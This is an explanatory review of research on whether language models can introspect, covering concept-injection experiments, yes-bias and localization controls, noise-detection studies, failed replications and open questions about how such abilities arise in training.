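# How introspective abilities might arise in language models during training

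## What does it mean for a language model to know its own state?

In people, introspection is the ability to know one's own thoughts and feelings without observing one's own behaviour. Researchers have begun to look for something similar in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Some of these models can sometimes report a fact about their own internal activity that the text they were given does not reveal. For example, a researcher alters the numbers inside the network so that they represent the concept "bread", then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model answers that there seems to be one, about bread. Nobody deliberately trained this ability. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how it arose but have not yet established which is correct.

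Researchers studying language models have had to start by debating what would count as introspection, because psychology has no settled theory of it in humans. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some scholars tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion.

### Tokens, layers and training stages

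A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a long answer takes hundreds of these steps. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often.

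A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed when people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and they differ from one text to the next. Researchers who speak of a model's current internal state nearly always mean its activations.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (Gemma3-27B, an open Google model often used in this research, has 62). At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes the residual stream as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed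 matrix gives the scores for the next token. The middle layers do the computation in between, and researchers find directions in their activation space that represent particular concepts.

Through a mechanism called attention, a later position can also draw on results computed at earlier ones, which the model keeps in a key-value cache. A state from when the model was processing one sentence can thus affect its answer to a question several sentences later, even if no visible word records that state. Any self-report that relies on internal states rather than visible text has to use some route like this.

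Language models are trained in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled character. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the weights so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. The stages vary between developers, but one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, went through them in this order. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the publicly available copies of this network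 from the end of each stage.

### Facts, habits and current states

A model that writes "I am a large language model" has said something true about itself, but it could have learned this the same way it learned the capital of France. This kind of knowledge comes from text about language models or from training examples in which the assistant describes itself, so the model can state it without using any information about its internal state.

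A model's knowledge of its own habits is harder to explain away. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their predisposition. In other experiments, models predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt. Both kinds of experiment concern a model's tendencies, which it has even when it isn't acting on them.

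Access to a current internal state differs from knowledge of a habit, since the state may last for only a single conversation or a few tokens. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes keeping the word "introspection" for access to current states and using terms such as "self-modelling" or "self-knowledge" for habits. The distinction affects how we explain the origins of these abilities, because training stores habits in the weights and might also store descriptions of them there, but no training example can specify what a researcher will later insert into the model's activations.

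### Four criteria and two rival definitions

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, lists four criteria that a self-report must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness. The simplest is that the report must be accurate. A model fails this criterion if it claims knowledge it lacks or gives a false account of how it did a calculation.

The second criterion, grounding, requires a model's report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate but fails this criterion, because the model learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its own network.

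A model's report about its internal state can be accurate and grounded even if the model inferred it from reading its own output. Suppose researchers steer a model so that it brings every subject back to one topic. After a few sentences, the model may remark that it keeps returning to that topic. The internal state caused this remark, but it did so through the text the model had already written, and any reader of the transcript could have said the same. Lindsey's internality criterion excludes such cases by requiring that the state's causal influence on the report not run through the model's own sampled output.

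Metacognitive representation is the subtlest of Lindsey's four criteria. It requires a model's report of its state to derive from an internal representation of that state, something like "a thought about love", and not just from an impulse to say the word. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to write "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes the next word "love". The finished sentence is true, and an internal state caused it, but the network may not have represented that state before producing the word.

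Lindsey tests for such representations indirectly, through a yes-or-no question, and does not claim to have shown them directly. Injecting a vector for "bread" may well push a model to write "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would push the model towards "yes". If the model answers yes after an injection and no otherwise, some extra processing step seems to link the concept to the answer. Researchers disagree about whether an injection could change the answer in a more mundane way.

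In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) defend a different, "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply the definition to two cases. In one, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was asked to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times. The report doesn't meet the definition, because Gemini had not read the poem aloud and was most likely imitating how human writers talk.

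Comșa and Shanahan's other case meets their standard. They asked the older Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described this as simple and factual, and answered that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote a much stranger sentence and answered that its temperature was high. The temperature shaped the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its answer. Comșa and Shanahan consider this causal chain sufficient, even though the temperature affected the answer only through the text.

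Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says they have a fever. The lightweight definition counts this as introspection, though few people would. Song and colleagues instead require privileged access, meaning that the process must yield information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which builds a stricter test on this proposal, gives hunger as the everyday example, since people know they are hungry without watching themselves eat.

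Song and colleagues also reran the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini, varying both the request and the temperature, which ranged from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Given the same kind of evidence, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures, and both kinds of judgement were no better than chance. This is good evidence that the reports came from general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like. We can infer little from it about other internal states, and Song and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger or better models might introspect.

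Lindsey finds the definition from Song and colleagues more compelling than the lightweight one, but it differs from Lindsey's own four criteria. The criteria concern how a report arises, while Song and colleagues compare its reliability and the computation it requires with an outsider's. A report based on a faint internal signal might arise in the right way and still be less reliable than an outsider's guess that takes little computation. The comparison also depends on what the outsider is allowed to see, since someone with access to the model's activations can sometimes identify a concept from them with very little computation.

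From here on, introspection means accurately reporting an internal state when that state causes the report through an internal route, without the model reading its own output. This definition includes the first three of Lindsey's criteria. Whether a given case also meets the fourth is a separate question. The definition does not involve consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan refer to "internal" rather than "mental" states for this reason, and Lindsey also sets aside the question of subjective experience.

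### How concept injection works

Conversation alone cannot show whether a model is introspecting or producing a plausible story, because nobody knows independently what the model's state was. Lindsey's method, concept injection, avoids this problem by putting a known state into the model.

To make a steering vector for bread, the researcher gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at a chosen layer on the last token before the reply begins, which is the colon after the word "Assistant". The researcher repeats this with 100 baseline words, such as desks, jackets, gondolas and laughter, and averages the results. Subtracting this average from the bread activations removes what all such requests have in common and leaves the steering vector.

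In a fresh conversation, the researcher adds that vector to the residual stream at the same layer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, who repeated the experiment on other models, write the operation as

h′ = h + α · v

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v the concept's vector, and α the strength of the injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through the network.

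In the first message, a user claims to be an interpretability researcher with access to the model's internals. The user says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The assistant's turn contains only "Ok." The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through the model's reply.

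Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. To succeed, a reply must be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought and correctly identify the concept. The claim must come before the concept word or together with it. A reply that denies any injection, starts talking about bread and then corrects itself fails, because by then the model could have read the word in its own output. Under the grading instructions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a reply also fails if it denies having thoughts or being able to introspect. More leniently, the instructions count "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word as a success, although this phrasing is rather close to the "love" case that the fourth criterion excludes.

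The method gives two measures, which later work keeps separate. Detection is saying that something was injected, and identification is naming it. Identification is less surprising, since a network with a bread vector added near its end will tend to write "bread" anyway. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* isolates identification with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. The prefilled text already includes a report of an injected thought, so the model only has to complete the sentence with a concept. Detection is harder to explain, because the model has to respond to whether its activations fit the rest of the context.

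### What Lindsey found

Lindsey injected vectors for 50 randomly chosen words into nine publicly available Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at strength 2, Opus 4.1 both detected and identified the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

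These numbers are imprecise. Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% means around ten successes, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from roughly 11% to 33%. Choosing the best layer and strength after trying many also slightly inflates the result. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, a model that guessed "yes" at random could not produce both the 20% and the zero, and it would hardly ever guess the right word.

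At low injection strengths, the model usually denied that anything was there. Sometimes the concept still appeared in its reply. With the vector for "ocean" injected, the model once denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model talked about vegetables or dust as if they were in front of it, or produced garbled text. It succeeded most often with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them on only 9 trials out of 100.

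The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. When Lindsey dropped the explanation and simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. (The same paper contains separate experiments on prefilled words, on telling injected concepts from text, and on deliberate control of activations.)

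The base models that Lindsey tested did not show the ability. They generally had a fairly high false positive rate, and none made more correct identifications than false alarms. The false positive rate has to be subtracted from the score because a model that often says yes will "detect" many injections. The result suggests that post-training is the stage that matters, but it does not show what post-training contributed. It also does not explain the differences among the finished Claude models, which differ in pretraining as well.

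### Which models researchers have tested since

Lindsey ran these experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure describes models that were current in 2025. Follow-up studies have mostly used open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the core finding in Alibaba's Qwen-32B and found signs of it in two larger models. Its experiment injects the concept only while the model processes the first turn of the conversation, so any trace must reach the later question through the key-value cache.

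Lederman and Mahowald tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* covers Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In November 2026, *Did I See It or Think It?* extended the method to six models that take images as well as text. On 34.7% of trials, one of these, Gemma-3-27B, detected and named the injected concept without claiming to see it in the picture.

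| Model | Source | Reports an injection | Names the right concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 61% | 3.3% | 0% |

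The rows do not rank the models, because the papers measure them differently. Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent replies from their rates and average over strengths for each layer, and the table shows the best layer for each measure. The other two papers use different prompts, settings and grading. In every row, though, the detection rate is well above the identification rate. Qwen3-VL-8B is the extreme case, since it reported most injections but could hardly ever say what they were. A theory of where the ability came from may therefore have to explain how models sense that something is off more than how they read particular thoughts.

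### How it works and why it arose

Discussions of these results often conflate two questions. The first is how the ability works in a trained model, meaning which layers and components turn an altered residual stream into the answer "yes". Researchers can study this by removing components, adding vectors and observing what changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* partly answers this question by finding that some components respond to the injected vector and suppress later components that otherwise produce a default "no".

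The other question is why training produced this ability. Lindsey points out that the models never experienced concept injection during training, and infers that the mechanism must have developed for some other functional purpose. That goes slightly too far, since the mechanism might be a by-product of other changes and have had no purpose. Identifying the circuit would not show why it developed. One network could have the circuit because checking its own activations for consistency improved its predictions, while another could have the same circuit because it came along with a learned habit of answering "no" to odd questions about itself. To find out which happened, researchers have to compare models at different points in training, or change the training and see whether the ability still appears.

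## Do the experiments show self-access or something simpler?

When a researcher injects a concept into a model, the injection can affect the model's self-report through more than one path. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) uses the term "causal bypassing" for an intervention that produces a correct self-report through a path that does not include the state being reported.

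In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model to prefer risky gambles, and the model then correctly described its attitude to risk. The training changed how the model chooses, but it may also have stored a fact in the weights, such as "I am risk-seeking". If the model's answer comes from that stored fact, it doesn't depend on the preference, and the model would still call itself risk-seeking if the preference vanished. The answer would be correct only because the same training produced both the preference and the description.

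Concept injection has the same weakness when the model is asked to name the concept, since a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection. Morris and Plunkett thought the yes-or-no answer about whether an injection had occurred was safer evidence. A vector for text in capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection, and they saw no way for it to produce a "yes" except through the model's altered state. They later added a note that this argument might not hold either.

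### A general push towards "yes"

Steering may simply disturb the network in a way that makes it say "yes" more often, whatever the question. Victor Godet tested this in *Introspection or confusion?* on a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters and several smaller models. He made a steering vector from the difference between "Hi! How are you?" and the same greeting in capitals, added it at the last token of the prompt, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Without steering, the model always answered no. With enough steering, it sometimes answered yes, but it also sometimes answered yes when asked whether 1+1=3.

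Counting answers can hide this effect, so Godet measured a continuous quantity, the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives the two words before it picks one:

Δ = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A question that the model confidently answers with "no" starts with a very negative Δ. For a scrambled state, Δ averages around zero, so almost any disturbance raises it. If the injection question starts at −4 and the arithmetic question at −8, and steering adds 5 to both, the first rises to +1 and its answer flips to "yes", while the second reaches only −3 and stays "no". A researcher who counted only the answers would conclude that the model detects injections and still knows its arithmetic. In Godet's plots, the curves for the two questions followed the same pattern across layers and steering strengths.

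*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. Before any injection Δ was −3.96, so the model favoured "no" by about 52 to 1. A strong injection at the first layer raised Δ by 3.19, which looked like detection with 97.3% accuracy after correction for the starting preference. But the same injection raised Δ by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations, so the yes-or-no test gave no evidence of introspection in this model. *Introspection or entropy?* extended the logit comparison to 14 open models from five families and traced the shifts to one property of the prompt, how confident the model's yes-or-no answer was before the injection.

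Lindsey had anticipated the problem and asked Claude other questions whose answer is normally no. Steering at the strengths used in the main experiment did not make Claude say yes to them more often. Godet objects that Lindsey did not publish the data for these controls and that answer rates are the wrong thing to compare, as the worked numbers show. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the logits of Claude Opus 4.1.

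Logit measurements from two of the largest open models count against a general push toward "yes". Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B received an injection and denied it. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix early, to read off the relative probability of "yes" and "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its value without an injection, and the late layers then suppressed it. On ordinary questions whose correct answer is no, injection substantially lowered the ratio. A general push toward "yes" would have raised it on both kinds of question.

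This test does not rule out a narrower bias toward agreeing with strange suggestions. Lederman and Mahowald also wrote questions that resemble the injection prompt but should still get a "no". Under steering at layer 30, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When asked whether *another* model had received an injection, Qwen said "yes" at many layers as often as it did when asked about itself. They therefore rely only on layers where Qwen says "yes" clearly more often to the question about itself than to the others. The remaining effect exists at some settings, in addition to a sizeable tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

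Results in middle-sized models are mixed. A reader who repeated Godet's test on Google's Gemma 2 models found that a "sandwich" vector clearly separated the injection answer from the control answer, while a "water" vector left them much closer together. Clear separations were more common in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 9-billion one. The push towards "yes" is real and probably accounts for the whole effect that the yes-or-no question measures in small models, but it is a poor explanation of the results in the largest ones.

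### Finding the altered sentence

Godet's next experiment, in *Introspection via localization*, replaces yes-or-no answers with a choice among five sentences. The prompt lists five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and Godet adds a concept vector at the tokens of one of them. A prefill starts the model's reply by agreeing that it detects a thought, located in "SENTENCE", so the next token has to be a number. Each trial repeats the test five times with the same vector and sentences, injecting the vector into each sentence in turn. A model that always picks sentence 3 is therefore right one time in five, which is chance.

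Gemma3-27B chose correctly on 98% of 50 predictions when the injection was at the 18th of its 62 layers. Even models with about a billion weights beat chance, and accuracy rose with size. This surprised Godet, who wrote afterwards that it had changed his mind and that small models might detect the injection but fail to report it in words. Hahami and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose yes-or-no answers had turned out to be uninformative. It picked the right sentence out of ten up to 88% of the time and judged which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy.

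An injection might mark its sentence as the answer to any question. As a control, Godet changed the question to "Which sentence do you prefer?", and accuracy fell to chance. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, ran a fuller version of this control on eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights. They replaced the injected concept with meaningless disturbances: dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise, which adds a small random number to each activation. All eight models were at least about 80% accurate at telling which of two sentences had been disturbed, and most reached 100%.

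Fornasiere and colleagues then disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these questions wrong. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of the content questions correctly. For most models, they also ruled out the possibility that the disturbed sentence looked less probable as text.

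The models may not represent what they locate as a thought, though. Another reader of Godet's post gave Qwen 2.5 14B five sentences and asked which was "abstract". The model did at least as well as on the original question. The vectors ran from specific words to generic ones (from dog to animal, for instance), so they may really have encoded abstractness. Godet took the result as further confirmation, since an altered sentence might well seem more abstract or stand out. The result fits at least as well with the model having detected a difference between the sentences and reporting it under any label that roughly suits.

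Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how much localization requires of a model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations from outside, to identify which of nine sentences had received an injection. They then compared the probe's answers with the model's own at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B.

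| Point in pretraining | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

With random weights, before any training, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time. In a separate test on random networks with no question in the prompt, a probe could still detect strong injections 256 tokens later. Attention carries a disturbance forward whether or not the network has learned anything. Training therefore only has to create a way of turning this existing signal into an answer.

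The disturbances in these experiments are also very large. Rubin and colleagues added a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector at the first layer, and they estimate that the 88% result in Llama-3.1-8B used one about twice as long. The results also depend heavily on the injection site. OLMo's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they moved the injection from the first layer to layer 6, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell to chance beyond layer 8. Lindsey got the best results from Claude by injecting about two thirds of the way through the network. Locating a very large early disturbance and reporting a concept from a late one may well be separate abilities.

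Later work on model internals gives some support to Godet's guess that detecting a disturbance and reporting it are different steps. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten token positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or report no change. In three model families, they found a small group of attention heads (the units that move information between positions) in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a change. They call these gate heads. A second group in a later layer, the router heads, helps select the position. Intervening on the gate heads could suppress the report even while the router heads still supplied the location.

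### An urge to mention the concept

The comments on Morris and Plunkett's post raised a subtler way the yes-or-no test could fail. In the example, a playwright stands to win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The playwright writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything, and the patient says yes and describes an aardvark. Nobody in the story has looked inward, and the playwright wrote the "yes" only to make room for the word.

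Steering might cause a model to report an injected concept without any step in between that represents the fact that something unusual has happened. A vector for "ocean" can make a model write a sentence about walking on the beach that leads up to the word, and usually doesn't make it just repeat "ocean". Models do sometimes choose earlier words to suit later ones. If the only natural way to mention the ocean in response to a prompt is to say "yes, I detect a thought about the ocean", then a model that is inclined to write about the ocean will tend to say that.

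Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invites the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it doesn't detect an injected thought. If the injection only made the model more likely to mention the ocean, it could now answer "no" and then mention it. Someone who had discussed the objection with Lindsey reported in the comments that the results were similar to the original ones, but gave no figures. The commenter who had raised the objection accepted this as decent evidence but still urged caution. The same exchange included a proposal for a harder test, in which the model is told that the researcher sometimes injects thoughts about some other named concept. That wording would push a model without self-access towards "no".

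Experiments with meaningless disturbances answer this objection more directly, because random noise gives the model no concept to mention. Fornasiere and colleagues showed each model one sentence at a time and asked whether they had applied a perturbation. On untouched sentences, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that left ordinary comprehension intact, most models said yes to at least 66% of the sentences with dropout and 95.9% of those with noise. The same disturbances barely changed the answers to unrelated questions, such as whether an English sentence was in French. Three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did worse. So a tendency to mention the injected concept might contribute to some of the "yes" answers after a concept injection, but models can also report a disturbance when there is no concept to mention.

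### Noticing that something is off and guessing what

If a model says "yes" in order to talk about bread, its next move should be to name bread. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B usually names something else. In 4,733 replies the model reported an injection and named a specific wrong concept, and in 3,542 of them, or 74.8%, that concept was "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Leaving the apples out, Qwen's guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that the researchers had injected, and Llama's wrong guesses leaned the same way. They look like what comes to hand when someone asks for a word. (Asked simply to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Asked to pick a random word, it gives it only 2.4%, so the habit depends a good deal on the phrasing.)

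Lederman and Mahowald argue from this that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something unusual has happened but not what it is. They attribute correct names to steering, which keeps raising the probability of the concept word while the model writes. Three further experiments test whether detection and naming can occur separately.

The first experiment replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the concept word, so that the transcript contained an unexplained "Bread." This alone never led either model to claim an injection. Combined with an actual injection at layer 35, it raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. Seeing the word in the transcript helps the model guess the concept more than it helps the model detect the injection.

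The second experiment switched the steering off before the model began to reply. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. The third experiment measured when the model's guesses appeared in the reply. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in. Correct ones came later, with a delay of about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. If the model had recognised the concept when it detected the injection, there would be no obvious reason for the right word to appear later than the wrong one.

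Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to a famous 1977 psychology paper in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often have no access to its causes and supply a plausible story instead. Their strongest evidence was that outside observers, asked to guess the reasons, gave much the same answers as the people themselves. The answer "apple" resembles such a story, since anybody could have guessed a common, concrete noun. The comparison fits detection less well, because Nisbett and Wilson studied how people explain past choices, not whether they notice a disturbance as it occurs.

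*Latent Introspection* provides evidence against a completely content-blind mechanism. In its experiment, a model could pick the injected concept from a list of nine more often than chance, even though the steering had ended before the question came. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a stored trace of the concept can make its name more likely without the model recognising the trace as an injected thought, which is causal bypassing again. Neither side has an experiment that distinguishes the two explanations.

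Two Qwen models also seem to detect which kind of disturbance occurred, beyond the fact that something was unusual. Fornasiere and colleagues applied either dropout or noise to a model's activations on a sentence and asked the model which they had used. Qwen3-32B initially had a strong preference for the word "dropout", but it chose the right label more often as either disturbance grew stronger. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", for which it had almost no initial preference, it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", gave the same pattern. The other models did not show this ability, although most could learn the distinction from examples in the prompt. According to the models' technical reports, neither disturbance was used in their training. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that a probe could easily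 separate the two disturbances, and that the puzzle is how the network came to connect a word learned from text with an event in its own activations.

### Altered text and altered activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard with two conditions in *Can LLMs Introspect?* The first is a form of privileged access, which requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not have provided. The second is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state was manipulated". They apply these conditions to two kinds of experiment.

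In one kind of experiment, a model predicts labels derived from its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B short first-person sentences, some of which describe a moral violation ("I told my baby I hated her when she cried"). They sorted the sentences into two groups based on the model's activations, showed it labeled examples, and had it label new sentences. The model did well, and they interpreted this as self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues point out that the model could succeed by detecting that one group contains the immoral acts. When they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction that defines the groups, the new groups still reflected a real property of the activations but no longer matched anything in the text. The model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the larger group. In a variant where the groups followed the activations'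 main axis of variation, a classifier given only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

This removes the evidence for privileged access in that experiment. It is weaker evidence that such access is missing, because the network may not use an arbitrary direction. Ji-An and colleagues had themselves found that success depends on how interpretable a direction is and how much of the variation it explains.

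Singh and colleagues grant that concept injection meets their first condition, because the text stays fixed. But they object that the usual design has only normal and injected trials, so "someone intervened on my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone and puts an instruction in the prompt: "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X."

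Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives and a fair number of detections. Both also classified many gaslight trials as injections, but that alone doesn't count for much against them, since the only options were an injection or nothing. When Singh and colleagues added a third option for a manipulation of the text, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that there had been an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original effect and also failed with three options.

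The experiment shows that these models' reports are not specific to interventions on activations. Singh and colleagues do not infer that the models lack self-monitoring, since a system could monitor its states accurately without being able to tell whether a given state came from the prompt or from a researcher. Similarly, a person can know that they are anxious without knowing whether an email or too much coffee caused it.

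Their second condition is harder to test by any behavioural method. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activation vector exceeds a threshold. It would detect many injections, and its reports would depend directly on the internal state, but nothing in it would represent that state *as* a state of the system. The rule would meet the definition of introspection used here, because its report is accurate and reaches the output by an internal route, but it would fail Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single linear direction accounts for detection, so a rule this simple is unlikely in the model it studied, but a more elaborate rule could have the same limitation. Researchers on animal minds had a similar dispute about whether monkeys monitor their own uncertainty, and Singh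 and colleagues note that progress there required neural evidence as well as behavioural evidence.

### Null results and wider replications

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the broadest negative result so far, covering eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered a point in the residual stream, an attention head or a learned feature while the model answered ordinary benchmark questions, then asked it whether anything had changed. Matched sham runs left the network unaltered. Over 11,216 pairs, the probability that an altered run got a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting half, was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

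Two checks show that the method could have detected an ability to report such changes. A model that Ferrara had trained to report them classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the intervention, a linear probe could tell altered from sham runs with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. The information was in the activations but did not reach the answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but the information did affect its stated confidence, which was lower after an intervention, enough to score 0.647.

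Small model size may explain part of Ferrara's null result, since Lederman and Mahowald worked with models more than 15 times as large. It cannot explain all of it, because Fornasiere and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, among other models, detected noise. They disturbed every layer across an entire sentence, whereas Ferrara altered one object at a time. Most likely, small models report large disturbances but miss modest ones.

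The effect is fragile even in large models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* searched over layers and strengths and found no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion. Lederman and Mahowald counted up to 12.9% correct identifications in the same model. The two studies used different settings and different standards for success, and the results depend heavily on both.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviewed a year of this research for Eleos AI Research. Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models, tested how well the results could be explained without introspection, and examined how a trained self-image, in which an AI denies having mental states, affects the answers. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that the complicating factors generally undermine the case for introspection, since they can produce much of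 what looks like it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders cannot examine, and Shiller thinks researchers with access must now show that those models differ from the open ones. That burden of proof seems fair for results on naming concepts, but it is harder to apply to the localization results, which anyone can reproduce on open models and which a push towards answering "yes" cannot explain.

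### What would still need an origin

Godet's first experiment, taken alone, shows only that a model's answer drifts when someone disturbs the network, which leaves no self-knowledge to trace back to training. But the same small models can also find the altered sentence. The architecture supplies the signal without training, and during pretraining OLMo went from chance to 89.6% at reading it. Nobody rewarded the model for this ability, so it needs an explanation, whether or not it counts as introspection.

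The playwright objection would reduce the problem to two familiar abilities: choosing words under the influence of steering and planning a few words ahead. Pretraining on human text could plausibly produce both. But the objection wouldn't explain why models report noise, which gives them no word to lead up to.

Lederman and Mahowald's account leaves more to explain. Nobody had tampered with the network's activations before, yet it had acquired a detector for tampering, and late layers that usually suppress the detector's output. The detector is simpler because it doesn't register content, but the account still has to explain how even a generic anomaly detector arose.

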